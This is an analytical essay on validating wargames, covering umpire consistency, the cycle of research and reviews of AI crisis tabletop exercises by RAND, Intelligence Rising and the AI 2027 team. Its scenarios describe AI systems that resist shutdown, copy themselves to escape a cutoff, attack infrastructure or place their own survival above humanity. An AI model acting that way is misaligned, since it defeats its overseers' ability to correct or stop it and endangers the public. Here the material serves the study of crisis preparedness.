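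He still considers professional games valuable. Building one forces designers to analyze a situation thoroughly, and playing it lets leaders practice making decisions and seeing the other side's point of view. A game can provide these benefits even if it uses a wrong hit probability. His evidence for the benefits comes largely from handbooks and books by wargamers, so it is weaker than his evidence of errors. He also writes that professional games have been wrong about future conflicts more often than not. His examples show that serious errors occurred, but not how common they were, because many games remain classified or lost.

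### Do umpires agree?

An umpire can introduce errors that checking the rules will not reveal. To test human umpires, organizers could have two of them rule separately on the same 50 recorded moves. Suppose each umpire lets 35 moves succeed, and they agree on 42, or 84 percent. Two umpires who ruled at random with those success rates would agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for chance agreement: (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

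A validation result would apply only to the umpires who were tested. In the report by Downes-Martin and colleagues, Hanley recalls that officers who umpired at the Naval War College in the 1980s learned the limits of their combat models and used their own judgment outside those limits. When the games turned to other kinds of conflict after the Cold War, this expertise disappeared within about three years, the length of one posting.

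Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested AI umpires in a similar way. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is mainly about AI judges, which researchers use to grade open-ended work by other AI systems. Such work often has no answer key, just as a move in a free-form game has none, so Epstein asks whether the procedures wargamers developed for umpires would also help AI judges.

Epstein's test used nine scripted games about the aftermath of the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The players submitted 378 actions in total, each with a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against. An umpire converted each action's claimed chance and arguments into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire.

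In one example, a player claimed an action had a 60 percent chance of success. The game's rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll for the player's arguments, so a roll of 10 succeeded. When the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the action freely, it set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

Epstein then had each model rule on the same actions again. When the models started from the rules, as semi-rigid umpires do, Opus 5 changed 2.9 percent of outcomes and Gemini changed 6.1 percent. When they judged freely, they changed 15.9 and 13.5 percent, respectively. Replacing one model with the other under free judgment changed 17.5 percent of outcomes. That is about 3 points more than rerunning the same model would change, and nine games are too few to confirm the difference.

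Using the same die roll also hides some disagreement. Targets of 9 and 12 give different results only when the die shows 9, 10 or 11, which happens 15 percent of the time. So if 15 percent of outcomes change, an action's chances of success under the two sets of rulings differ by about 15 percentage points on average.

An organizer who compares only success rates can miss many changes in individual results. A panel of four AI models changed 40 of the outcomes the rules gave, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279.

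Those changes can affect a game's conclusions. A new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work in 6 of 9 games under the rules and in all 9 under the panel, and the count also changed whenever a model ruled a second time. This finding depended on only 15 rulings, while another that depended on 190 barely changed. Epstein sensibly recommends reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on. In the Rowan game, whether Rowan escapes might depend on a single ruling per run, about whether the order to cut it off worked.

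An umpire can be consistent and still be wrong. The rigid rules are perfectly consistent, but they base the target on the player's own claim, so a player who exaggerates gets an easier roll. Epstein did not compare any rulings with human rulings or real events, and he tested a game engine from his own organization. His results are useful evidence about how often these umpires change their rulings, but they give no reason to think that the steadier rulings were more realistic.

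### Why players are harder to validate than formulas

Suppose the Rowan game calculates how long a model takes to copy itself by dividing the model's size by the speed of the connection. A model of 2,000 gigabytes would need about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. Engineers can time twenty transfers, compare the results with the formula and correct the formula if necessary.

They can't do this with the person who plays the laboratory's director. She may decide differently the second time because she remembers the first, and another player might never have made the same decision. People also check a model against a codified body of knowledge, which DoD calls a "referent", and none exists for how laboratory executives handle a crisis like Rowan. Even a real director playing herself would know that her company was not at risk.

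It is also hard to validate how a player portrays a foreign leader. DoD makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on whether models accurately represent foreign forces and capabilities. The agency can compare a missile's range with intelligence reports, but it will seldom have enough of the leader's past decisions to test whether the player would fire the missile when the leader would.

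Hanley argues that variation between runs is not a sign of invalidity. No two baseball games have been exactly alike and no war has repeated itself, so a simulation that always produces the same result is not a more valid picture of war. He is right, but the variation still makes testing harder. If two runs end differently, an observer can't tell whether the players had good reasons to differ or one group was unsuited to its role. Separating these explanations would take many runs and many real cases. Researchers face the same obstacle when they calibrate language models against people.

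The tests that remain can exclude some unsuitable players. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that organizers set standards for players, identify conflicts of interest, and record in the final report any expertise the players lacked. John Lillard, a member of the group, adds that players won't behave realistically if work from their own offices keeps interrupting them. The setting can distort play even when the players are ideal. Curry watched soldiers train on a computer simulation of combat and noticed that they regrouped unrealistically fast after storming a building, because they were sitting close together in a quiet room.

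### Practitioners disagree about "valid"

In 2017 the Military Operations Research Society convened a working group, chaired by Downes-Martin, that agreed on a short definition of validity. Its members then wrote separate papers that contradict each other. Gil Cardona, of the US military's European Command, calls a game valid if it meets its objectives and the sponsor leaves satisfied. Gary Schnurrpusch, a consultant with a background in naval analysis, wants a game to have a factual or at least plausible foundation, including weapon data from current tests if it is set in the near future. Roger Meade, of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, thinks assumptions need only be possible, since games are good for examining improbable situations.

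Schnurrpusch and Meade could both be right about different games. Assumptions need only be possible if the game is meant to find out what might go wrong, but anything unrealistic in them carries over into a count of outcomes. Cardona's standard is harder to defend, because a deceptive game would also satisfy its sponsor. The group worried about such games and proposed that the opposite of a valid game is one that looks valid but leads the sponsor into a bad decision, for instance because advocates of a new weapon sat on the team that judged how well it worked.

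The group wants independent reviewers to examine the assumptions, data, adjudication and analysis, and doesn't want sponsors to play on the friendly side or umpire. Merle Robinson, another member, estimates that checklists and peer review would add about 20 percent to development time and cost. That seems reasonable for a game that could influence a major purchase, though probably not for an afternoon's training.

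Perla borrows from social science the distinction between internal validity, which for him concerns whether a game's process is sound, and external validity, which concerns whether its insights hold in the world. He thinks external validity matters most, and that analysts who attack games for lacking rigor look only at the process. Subjectively, he considers an insight valid if he believes it enough to act on it, but a vivid, misleading game could also give him that confidence. His objective test is whether events later prove the insight right, but a sponsor usually has to decide before then. The sponsor can at least check the game's process in time, though this is an imperfect substitute.

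### What government auditors found

*Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of the Pentagon's analytic wargames by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 13 quality principles that defense organizations commonly use. GAO also found that the Pentagon had not assessed whether it had enough wargaming capacity of its own, or the risks of relying on contractors and outside research centers. The Pentagon kept information about games in systems that did not share data, and none of the military services had standard education or qualifications for wargamers.

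GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with them. Three now count as implemented. The Navy set qualification requirements for game directors, developers and analysts in 2023, and the Naval War College developed a two-week introductory course in 2026. The Air Force and Space Force have also set education standards. The other seven recommendations remain open, including those for the Army and Marine Corps. As of December 2025, the Pentagon had not updated GAO on its promised review of wargame providers or on a study of how to share information.

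These reforms mostly concern staffing and record-keeping, and trained staff can still run a game with the wrong tank data. The open recommendation on sharing data may matter most for validation. Brewer and Curry both want researchers to compare large numbers of past games with what later happened, and researchers can't do that if the records are kept in systems that outsiders can't search.

### Should simulation standards apply to games?

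Curry's tank-shot example is a strong argument for holding games to the same standards as simulations. A wrong hit probability is just as wrong whether a person or a computer rolls the dice. DoD also lets organizations adapt validation to the importance of the decision and the risk of error, so following its policy need not be a huge burden. At a minimum, DoD asks them to document the version they tested and its intended use, assumptions and limitations, all of which any serious game report could include.

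Hanley warns that centralized standards would turn wargaming into a bureaucratic procedure and remove much of its benefit. Frederick Hartman, another member of the working group, considers the Pentagon's methods fairly straightforward for models but "tenuous at best" for games, because people don't act the same way each time. Their concern is reasonable, since a standard that rewarded repeatable results would favor scripted players and rigid rules. Organizers could then meet the standard by removing the independent decisions they had brought people in to make.

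Simulations also aren't always as well tested as the comparison implies. Hanley cites a rule of thumb that a combat model with 5,000 random variables, each off by about 10 percent, is accurate only to within a factor of about 7 (0.1 × √5,000). The rule is very rough, because the real error depends on how the model combines its variables. If the model added 5,000 similar quantities, independent errors would mostly cancel. But the example shows why checking each input separately doesn't establish that the whole model is accurate.

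The best approach is to apply the simulation standards to a game's data, rules and calculations, and to choose the other tests according to what the report claims. If the game reveals a gap that a telephone call can confirm, there is no need to test the players. If the report counts the runs in which players made a certain choice, it needs evidence that the umpire ruled consistently. A claim about how often real laboratories would make that choice also needs evidence that the players decide as real executives do, and no standard for simulations explains how to get that evidence.

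## Linking games to analysis and exercises

A wargame alone can't show how real executives or officials behave, but other methods can supply some of the missing evidence. Since the 1980s Peter Perla has argued that researchers should keep using questions and results from wargames, mathematical analysis and exercises with real forces to inform each of the other methods. He calls this the cycle of research.

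### Perla's cycle

In *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis*, Perla and Branting (1986) complained that people too often treated the US Navy's three methods as separate or even as competitors. They showed how the methods could work together by asking whether aircraft carriers could operate usefully in a particular area against Soviet submarines. Analysts would first calculate the chance of sinking a submarine before it fires and find out which sensor and weapon figures matter most. A wargame could then use those calculations, with naval commanders and civilian officials making the decisions. It might show how the rules for opening fire would change over time, or reveal an enemy reaction the analysts hadn't assumed. Finally, the Navy could practice the operation in the area and use the measurements to correct the analysts' figures. The next game could examine any problems that arose at sea.

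Each method covers something another leaves out. Campaign analysts adjust both sides' plans until each is close to its best, which removes blunders and averages away luck. A game includes both, though it often uses the analysts' mathematical models. An exercise shows whether crews can do what players ordered, but it can cost thousands of times as much as a game and seldom includes the highest commanders. Thompson (1982) warned in *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?* that forces may also perform differently in an exercise than in battle.

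A one-page summary, CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021), reduces the cycle to six exchanges.

| From | To wargames | To analysis | To exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargames | – | Questions to explore | Recommendations to try |
| Analysis | Theories to play out | – | Possibilities to try |
| Exercises | Practical limits | The realities of warfare | – |

Wargames, analysis and exercises are all artificial, so researchers have to correct them against history and real operations. Perla's *War Games, Analyses, and Exercises* (*Naval War College Review*, 1987) compared only these three methods. *Gaming the GIG* (Perla, Lopez and colleagues, 2005) added historical research, and *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (Perla, 2022) also included real-world operations. RAND made this kind of correction when it compared its Russia games with the war in Ukraine.

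The 2022 article also proposes a "Cycle of Learning", in which future officers and officials would learn their work through the same combination of methods. In his foreword to the same journal issue, Roennfeldt (2022) reports that Perla wants to integrate research and educational games. This could save money, and a class of officers may well notice a gap that researchers missed. But trainers choose events for their teaching value, so a count of outcomes from a combined game could mislead as badly as the 75 percent figure from the Rowan training game did.

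### Planning the follow-up

In 2017 the Pentagon's leaders were asking wargamers to build such a cycle, and Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, set out how to do it. She designed games at RAND and recommends five steps:

1. Plan the follow-up before designing the game.
2. Look for topics in the moments that surprised people.
3. Turn each topic into a specific research question.
4. Choose a method that suits the question.
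5. Change as little as possible between stages, and record every change.

Planning early includes budgeting. Nobody can know in advance what a game will turn up, but a sponsor can set aside money in the contract for a short follow-up study.

Bartels illustrates the value of surprises with a RAND project on deterring conflict in space. The team had built a game-theoretic model. To check it before programming thousands of cases, they asked experts to manage a crisis in a short manual game. The experts escalated in order to look strong, as the model predicted. They also took some actions purely to signal their intentions, which the model didn't include, and the team decided it had to add them. Finding this omission was probably more valuable than confirming the prediction, since experts on deterrence may have escalated because they had read the same theory as the modelers.

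The research question can be confirmatory or exploratory. Researchers use a confirmatory question to find out whether a result represents the real world. If the opponent in a game makes a clever and unexpected move, for example, they can look for signs of it in the real opponent's doctrine or past behavior. Researchers use an exploratory question to find out whether the result holds in other circumstances, such as with a different opponent or region. Another game with one change may be the best way to test that. Bartels warns that people who mistake exploration for confirmation may stop looking before they understand the problem.

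The advice to limit changes is the hardest to follow, because designers want to fix whatever went wrong last time. The early RAND experimenters who changed their format with every game improved the games but could no longer compare them. Some changes are unavoidable, such as when a formula replaces a human player. A written record of these changes at least lets readers judge what they can compare.

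### The 2019 dispute

Two years later, *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming* (Compton, 2019) attacked American wargaming on the website *War on the Rocks*. Compton, a senior analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, complained of million-dollar games that produced insights such as "Cyber will be very important in future warfights." He wrote that participants went home enthusiastic but could seldom name anything that most of them hadn't already known, and that many results did not hold up once analysts examined the assumptions behind them.

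Compton mainly criticized the organizations that run games for selling an event and taking no responsibility for the answer. He wanted "analytical ownership", meaning that one team designs the whole study, combines games with other methods, and explains why the results came out as they did. His department had set up teams to do this, and in six months a team might build as many as five rigid games and play 20 to 30 times, while analysts ran models to test the games' assumptions. He credited these studies with direct effects on war plans and major purchases, but named none of them, so outsiders can't check this.

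In *Rolling the Iron Dice*, Perla, Ewell and colleagues (2019) replied to Compton twelve days later. All of them worked at CNA, one of the federally funded research centers he had criticized. They agreed that some wargames are bad and that games need to be integrated with analysis and exercises, and they recognized his six-month studies as the cycle of research under another name. But they thought he was blaming the wrong people, because a research center can't decide what the Pentagon needs to know and does the work its sponsors pay for. They thought the department's own leaders should take responsibility.

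They also objected to the word "analytical". They argued that since the 1960s the Pentagon has judged every method by the standards of economics and the physical sciences, which are too narrow for games. This repeats the disagreement over whether simulation standards should apply to wargames. Compton has a better case than his critics when a game relies on a number that analysts can check, but not when the result is the players' reasons for a decision.

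Phillip Pournelle, a retired naval officer who had worked on both games and campaign analysis, had joined in between the two. In *Can the Cycle of Research Save American Military Strategy?*, Pournelle (2019) largely accepted Compton's criticism but thought it too sweeping. He wanted the services to work from common scenarios so that they could compare results. Perla and colleagues doubted that this would help much, because designers who preferred their own issues would find ways around the common scenarios.

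All three articles therefore support the same method and differ mainly over who is responsible for carrying it out. The CNA team is right that no contractor can order a fleet to sea to test an idea from a game. But a contractor can, without anyone's permission, tell a sponsor which findings nobody has checked and propose the next study. Some practitioners already give this advice. In Gordon's article on the government audit, Becca Wasser recommends always pairing a game's results with additional research.

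### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the Rowan game is played again, this time as the start of a cycle. During the first move, the government team can't agree on who may order the rental company to cut Rowan off. The duty officer thinks the minister has to sign the order, while the player running the responsible agency thinks she can give it herself. To keep the game moving, the umpire rules that the order goes out after two hours. In the debrief, the organizers write down two questions: who may give the order, and how long does it take?

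The questions are realistic. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write procedures for escalating an incident and practice them regularly.

A lawyer can answer the question about authority by reading the law. Suppose she finds that the duty officer, a government lawyer and the head of the agency must approve the order before the minister signs it. Analysts then estimate how long this takes. Each of the four needs about half an hour, which adds up to the umpire's two hours if everyone is available. But according to records of past night calls, each person is available only nine nights in ten, and if anyone is unavailable, the order waits until morning. If absences are independent,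 all four are available on about 66 percent of nights (0.9⁴), so the order would wait until morning about one night in three.

The government then holds an unannounced live drill at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. Real officials use their own telephones, and the drill ends when the minister signs an order against a test account. All four people answer, but getting the signature takes ten hours. The lawyer can't open the laboratory's confidential report at home, and the minister's staff refuse to wake him without a written summary. Neither the players nor the analysts had anticipated these obstacles.

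The process might go faster on another Sunday, so ten hours is not a reliable estimate of the usual delay. Officials may also sign more readily when the order affects only a test account and can't shut down a hospital. But one drill was enough to reveal that the lawyer lacked access.

The result also corrects the model with 81 futures, which assumed that officials never take more than three hours. Replacing three hours with ten raises the number of futures in which the plan fails from 42 to 44. The increase is small, but one of the two new failures is a case that an earlier Rowan game played out. In that game the three delays totaled 17 hours and Rowan needed 24, so the plan worked. If officials had taken 10 hours instead of 2, the delays would have totaled 25 hours and the plan would have failed. Giving the lawyer secure access from home might help, but a faster alert system still wouldn't,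 since everyone answered the telephone.

The organizers now redesign the game in two versions. In one, the umpire uses the ten hours from the drill. In the other, a new law allows the duty officer to issue a temporary order alone, which takes half an hour. Everything else stays the same, as Bartels advises. Suppose the laboratory team in the second version realizes that a single call could shut down its computers, and waits an extra twelve hours while its lawyers prepare. The new law would then make the whole process two and a half hours longer, even though it saves nine and a half hours in government.

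This one run shows only that a faster order could discourage early reporting. The organizers could next ask laboratory lawyers what they would advise, and study whether companies in other industries delay reports when regulators can act on them immediately.

### Adding a forecasting panel

After this turn of the cycle, the government still has no estimate of the probability that a real order would arrive in time. Bartels comes closest to providing one when she suggests asking a larger group of experts for a "wisdom of crowds" prediction about a surprising move in a game. Organizers could go further by asking a panel of forecasters to estimate probabilities for questions the game raised, and later scoring their forecasts, for instance with the Brier score.

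The Rowan game suggests questions such as these:

- Will officials sign the order within three hours in the next unannounced night drill?
- Will the government allow anyone below the minister to sign by the end of 2027?
- When a laboratory next publishes an account of such an incident, will it show that the laboratory told the government within six hours?

The players shouldn't make up the panel, because playing may make the scenario feel more likely than it is. It would be better to have two panels, with forecasters assigned at random. Both would receive the same background material, but only one would read the report on the game. Suppose the panel with the report gives a 30 percent chance that officials will sign within three hours, and the other panel gives 70 percent. If they take longer than three hours, the panels' squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49. One question would be little evidence,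 but if the readers of game reports did better over several dozen questions from different games, that would be direct evidence that games help people forecast.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. An official who sees the 30 percent forecast may fix the procedure before the next drill, which helps the government but makes the forecast impossible to score fairly. The organizers could avoid this by asking about a drill held under the present rules and sealing the answers until it ends.

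Questions about drills and new rules will be resolved within months or a few years, while questions about a real crisis may never be. A panel with a good record on drills and rules deserves some trust on crises, though how much is a matter of judgment. Its forecasts would still be more informative than those of a panel with no record.

### How often anyone completes a cycle

The best-known completed cycle is the US Navy's preparation for the Second World War. Perla and colleagues credit the combination of technical research, fleet exercises and Naval War College games with preparing the Navy's leaders. They also cite Halsey Alfa, a group at the college that has combined repeated games with detailed technical analysis for more than a decade and has influenced fleet experiments and purchases.

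Pournelle describes another case from the 1980s. A study group working for the head of the Navy used games and analysis to develop tactics in which aircraft, ships and submarines hunted Soviet submarines together. The captains in the group then took up leadership positions in the fleet and introduced the tactics there themselves, so adoption didn't depend on persuading other people to read a report. Pournelle adds that the tactics showed the Soviets they would lose, but he gives no evidence of what the Soviets thought.

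Games can usefully inform analysis even when no exercise follows. Vatne, Guttelvik and colleagues used a series of games in Norway to examine allied courses of action (*Wargaming for the Purpose of Knowledge Development*, 2022). The games exposed gaps in the researchers' knowledge of certain operations and weapons, as well as weaknesses in their collection of scenarios.

These examples show that organizations can complete the cycle, but they come mostly from people who took part or advocate the method, and nobody has counted the games that led to nothing. A completed cycle can also leave large errors in place. The Navy's 1936 rules still gave aircraft a minor role after years of games and fleet exercises.

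The usual obstacles are practical. A major exercise takes thousands of people and up to several weeks, so few ideas from games reach one. Pournelle blames the decline of the cycle after the Cold War on budget cuts, doubt about who the main enemy was, and the lack of anyone in charge. According to GAO, no single Pentagon office oversees all wargames, and sponsors may use the results as they see fit. Most games are also classified, so an analyst who could test a finding may never hear of it.

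Many sponsors want only one event. Appleget, Kline and Burks write in *Revamping Wargaming Education for the U.S. Department of Defense* that a regional commander's war plan gets one game at best, which pits his favorite course of action against the enemy's most likely one. Such a game is unlikely to raise awkward questions, and nobody has time to pursue any that come up. Even good analysis can come too late. Pournelle notes that the Pentagon assesses the services' proposed forces after the budget process has chosen them.

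Money should be less of an obstacle for a crisis like Rowan. The drill needed four officials, one night and a test account, so a government that can afford the game can probably afford the drill. Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle, since laboratories may not want to reveal how they would respond.

### When agreement counts

Bartels hopes that the strengths of one method will make up for the weaknesses of another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. Suppose officials think a finding is equally likely to be true or false. Suppose also that each of three methods supports a true finding 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. Support from one method raises the probability that the finding is true from 50 to 80 percent. If all three support it and their errors are independent, the probability is about 98 percent (0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³)).

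Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all three methods rely on the same wrong number, which makes them support the finding whether or not it is true. They would then agree on a true finding about 56 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8³) and on a false one about 11 percent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³). Their agreement would raise the probability that the finding is true only to about 84 percent. If the methods always made the same errors, agreement among all three would be no stronger evidence than the result of one.

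Shared errors are a serious risk in military research. Perla and Branting point out that analyses, games and exercises all use mathematical models and military judgment to decide who hits whom. For many modern weapons, little combat data exists to support either. So all three could agree that a new missile defense works because they took its success rate from the same manufacturer.

The cycle can make this worse, because its purpose is to pass results from one method to the next. In both the 81-futures model and the redesigned game of the Rowan case, the order arrives an hour too late if the laboratory reports after six hours and Rowan needs 24. But both rely on an umpire's ruling that the rental company would take nine hours, and the drill ended before any company had to act, so their agreement is not evidence that a real company would take nine hours.

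Organizers can limit the problem by recording where each number came from and by having some people work without seeing earlier results. For example, they could ask engineers at several rental companies how long a cutoff takes, and only then tell them what the umpire decided. The drill was a good check on the umpire's other ruling, that the government's order would take two hours, because the officials on the telephone were not using his number.

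## What AI crisis games have done and reported

Rowan is invented, but people have played crises about AI since at least 2018. Red Horizon, an exercise that year for senior leaders in government, the military and industry, took up to 70 players in American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams. *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon*, an account from Harvard University's Davis Center, describes an AI incident that brought the American team close to starting a nuclear war. The other teams noticed nothing unusual and learned about it only in the debrief.

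That result depended on keeping the teams apart, as Schelling recommended. RAND, which has probably run more AI crisis exercises than anyone else, puts everyone on one team instead. The origins of its method help explain this choice.

### The Day After method

RAND first used the method, called "The Day After", in a study of nuclear proliferation that Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) reported in *"The Day After..." Study*. According to *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a post on a gaming blog, the original aim was to survey the Washington policy community. RAND would run an exercise many times and look for the schools of thought likely to dominate debate in the near future.

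The exercise has three phases. Participants first decide how to respond to a crisis. They then face the situation a day later, when their response may not have worked. Finally, they return to the time before the crisis and discuss what preparations would have helped. Everyone responds as one group with no opponent, which makes the exercise easier to run.

RAND later applied the method to attacks on information systems. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry faced a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia. RAND ran the exercise six times, changing it along the way.

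Survey evidence is strongest about people like the respondents. Suppose twenty groups of officials discuss the Rowan crisis, and in most groups some want to seize the laboratory while others want to work with it. The discussions are fairly direct evidence that both views exist in government and that a proposal to seize a laboratory would meet resistance. They provide no evidence of what Rowan would do, because everything the officials know about Rowan came from the scenario.

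The survey's original purpose did include a kind of forecast. If the organizers predict that these two camps will dominate next year's debate, someone can check that prediction a year later against the hearings and policy papers. Such a forecast is easier to score than one about the crisis itself, because officials will debate AI policy whether or not the crisis happens.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND has adapted the method to crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some researchers define as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Ten to sixteen participants usually spend two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. Participants don't need to prepare, so RAND can easily repeat an exercise with different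 audiences.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report four runs of a game over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

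Nobody plays the AI agents, which never communicate with the committee. The designers write the second turn in advance, so nothing the committee decides in the first turn can prevent it. The exercise would therefore fail Sabin's test for a wargame. Participants also discuss courses of action that their staffs present. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* also reviews a 1973 RAND paper on scenario design, in which Peter deLeon warned that a menu of options might discourage players from devising new ones.

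Participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. A terrorist attack would call for a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. Participants realized that the United States could hardly mobilize against China and seek close cooperation with it at the same time.

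They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. This resembles the search for a robust plan in exploratory modeling, although the participants couldn't test whether the steps would work in each case.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. That seems right, but it isn't much of a discovery, since the designers concealed the attacker's identity in the first turn. The conflict between the two responses to China is more informative, because anyone can check the reasoning and a planner who had prepared for only one kind of attacker could easily have missed the conflict.

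Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled 33. All 11 participants in the last run were officials, while 33 of the 39 in the first three were analysts. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs a topic came up in without saying which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials and the analysts reasoned differently.

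Fifty people in four discussions also provide less information than fifty separate interviews, because group members influence each other. If opinions within a group have a correlation of 0.3, then by the formula for correlated runs of a language model, the four groups provide about as much information as 11 independent interviews. Asking participants to write down a recommendation privately before the discussion would largely solve this problem.

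The research questions also shape the findings. Smith and colleagues wanted to know which judgments participants were trying to make, which capabilities they wished for, and which "playbooks", or prepared plans, they thought someone should write. Asking participants in a crisis what they wish they had would produce a list even if the government were well prepared. Notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so some items reflect the analysts' interpretation. The items are still useful. For example, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but were unsure how, and they considered options ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

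The scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026. RAND never assigned it a probability, so the absence of such an attack in those months doesn't count against the exercise.

### Other Day After exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) comes closer to the method's original purpose. In six runs, participants learned that China would spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have achieved it already and wanted the government's support.

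Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to achieve AGI would gain a decisive advantage also favored a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed the government's usual procedures.

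This is useful knowledge about how people in the policy community reason. An official who wants colleagues to support an agreement with China now knows that their objections may depend on what they think AGI is and what the first country to build it would gain. She could start with those questions instead of the terms of the agreement.

In a third scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The 119 participants, spread across ten exercises, gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI makes biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate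 on the people who might misuse them.

These three reports cover 20 runs. When the first appeared in October 2025, Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per run, that is about 13 players in each. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives the total as "hundreds" of simulations. The 20 runs could be a fair sample of the rest, but the reports' findings are based only on those 20.

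RAND Europe, together with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the three exercises. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had received public money, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor offered an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

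Making the developer government-backed was a good choice because it gave officials a reason to hesitate. Acting against FlowGPT would have meant admitting their own failure and damaging a company they regarded as a strategic asset. A scenario with a foreign adversary would not have raised this problem. The officials also had to rely on the developer for information about FlowGPT because they could not evaluate it independently. Once the open-weight model appeared, they lost even their influence over that developer. Three exercises are too few to separate national differences from differences between individuals.

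### Games with competing teams

Researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed a very different game, Intelligence Rising. They presented an early version in 2019, intending it to complement research on AI strategy and to spread that research's main questions and findings. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes the aim as letting decision-makers test their assumptions about how AI might develop. The game now has five versions, including an online role-play game and a board game.

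Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game typically has four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, said attempts to make it much shorter had not worked. Unlike a Day After exercise, the game lets teams pursue conflicting goals and make secret moves, and a game master handles the results.

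By 2024, facilitators had run 43 games over four years, totaling almost 200 hours of play. They concluded that good outcomes almost always require coordination between companies or countries that have strong reasons to compete. They also concluded that few players both have the resources to affect AI development and understand its risks, and that those few can do a great deal of good or harm.

The conclusion about coordination is plausible, but it is hard to know how much of it came from playing the game. Many AI strategy researchers already considered competition dangerous, and the designers wanted the game to convey such findings. If a game's rules make racing dangerous, players will repeatedly find that it is. The facilitators who drew the lessons had also run the games. The game changed over the years, so a count across all 43 games would mix different versions, as the CSIS count of attacks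 on Japanese bases did.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The group also runs an exercise based on the scenario, with roles such as the US president, China and the head of an AI company. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* describes plans for an online version, eventually meant to reach millions of people, in which language models would play the other characters.

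In this exercise, a person plays the AI. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes doing so in a game with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and his character's abilities grew at the pace *AI 2027* forecasts. Dice determined the character's values at the start. The character was not evil, but he was supposed to put his own survival above doing right by humanity if he had to choose. Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one could probably devise better plans. Players could therefore defeat every human-played AI and still not know whether they could defeat a real one.

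The exercise can end very differently depending on its starting conditions. The humans won easily in one version, where an unusually competent and worried American government led an international pause in AI development, but the AIs won easily in another, where China had the competent and worried government. This could reflect a real difference between the two countries, because the United States has more computing power and influence. However, each result comes from a single game, and the scenarios differed.

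*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a game in which players in Washington shut down an AI worldwide after seeing it openly go rogue. The shutdown took several months, and by then a copy was hiding on a few computers. The players lost only in the sense that most of them agreed at the end that the AI would probably find a way to regain power. Nobody played out that last struggle, so the defeat was a shared judgment about superintelligence rather than an event in the game.

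The exercise and the scenario are not independent evidence either. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027* before its publication, and players now go through a scenario like it. If events in the exercise resemble those in *AI 2027*, one reason is that *AI 2027* drew on earlier games.

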